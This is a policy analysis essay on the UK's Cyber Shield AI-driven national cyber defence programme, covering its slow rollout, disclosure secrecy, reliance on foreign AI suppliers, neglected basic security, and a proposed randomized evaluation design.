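British policy has moved slowly compared with the threat. The National Cyber Action Plan was almost a year late, and shortly before its publication a House of Lords committee warned that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks (Martin, 2026, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). The government's policy paper acknowledges that young security companies struggle to win departments as customers. States can act quickly when they have clear authority, as CISA did when it gave federal agencies three days to deal with the Ray flaw. But that authority covered the government's own agencies, and Cyber Shield needs many private operators to cooperate.

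Secrecy can protect an investigation, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. CSIS notes that the American national security community has sometimes kept software flaws secret for intelligence use. It argues against doing so now because AI outside government can find flaws so quickly and at such scale. Secrecy caused another problem when cryptographic weaknesses were disclosed in December 2026, because operators learned of a danger but not which of their systems it affected. An agency could reasonably withhold attack methods until a repair exists, then publish what it knew and how long the repair took.

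Cyber Shield also depends on foreign technology, although it is presented as a "sovereign" defence. The NCSC wants to work with the leading AI developers, most of which are American. Stan quotes a minister's warning against Britain relying entirely on technology built overseas. Keast-Butler argued in her May speech that sovereignty needn't mean "made in the UK" if the country manages its suppliers, dependencies and data carefully. Keeping a model ready on one's own machines, as Hugging Face advises, would also help during a dispute with a foreign supplier.

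### Does a national shield distract from basic repairs?

Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, thinks most current victims of cyber attacks are failing at basic security rather than falling to the advanced AI attacks that Cyber Shield is meant to stop. He told Computer Weekly that his team commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and misconfigured systems.

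SecurityWeek replies that those problems already have solutions, even if organisations haven't adopted them, while Cyber Shield is meant for future threats that have no solution yet. That is a good reason to fund research, but not to expect agents to make up for neglected systems. For example, a blue agent can't install an update for an old hospital scanner if the manufacturer never wrote one.

Voluntary appeals haven't solved the problem either. Ministers wrote to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, about a pledge to improve cyber security. Fewer than 15 companies, or about 4%, had signed when it launched in July. In April, the UK government had promised £90 million to strengthen smaller businesses' cyber security, more than the budget for Cyber Shield's first phase. Funding basic repairs would probably improve security sooner than funding Cyber Shield, especially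 where a small operator would otherwise leave a known flaw unfixed.

AI may worsen the backlog before it reduces it. Just Security describes how the open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports of flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated ones. Mittelsteadt and colleagues find that the quality has since recovered, and that cURL now receives more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI. Volunteers therefore have more real flaws to repair, which is useful only if they have the time. In Computer Weekly, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive raises the same concern about a national scanner, asking whether anyone will act on its findings or they will "disappear into the abyss".

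### How to tell whether the programme works

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of Cyber Shield's effect, because a scanner can report thousands that nobody repairs. Incident counts are also ambiguous. RUSI's *Joseph Jarnecki Responds to National Cyber Security Centre's Annual Review* notes that "highly significant" incidents rose by 50% in the year covered by the 2025 review. Cyber Shield might reduce successful attacks while increasing the number that victims discover and report.

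CSIS finds that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. A national programme could run a better test by admitting organisations in random order and having independent testers attack both those that have joined and those still waiting. The testers would record how often they reached a critical system, how quickly each organisation fixed the flaws they exploited, and how often a defensive agent interrupted legitimate work.

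With 100 organisations in each group, a fall in the testers' success rate from 60% to 40% would be fairly clear evidence of a benefit, while a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be chance. Measuring the benefit through real breaches would take much longer. If 2% of organisations suffer a serious breach each year, halving that rate would mean one breach a year instead of two among 100 organisations. The NCSC already plans to start with selected government and critical-sector defenders before expanding, so it could run the comparison while the others wait.
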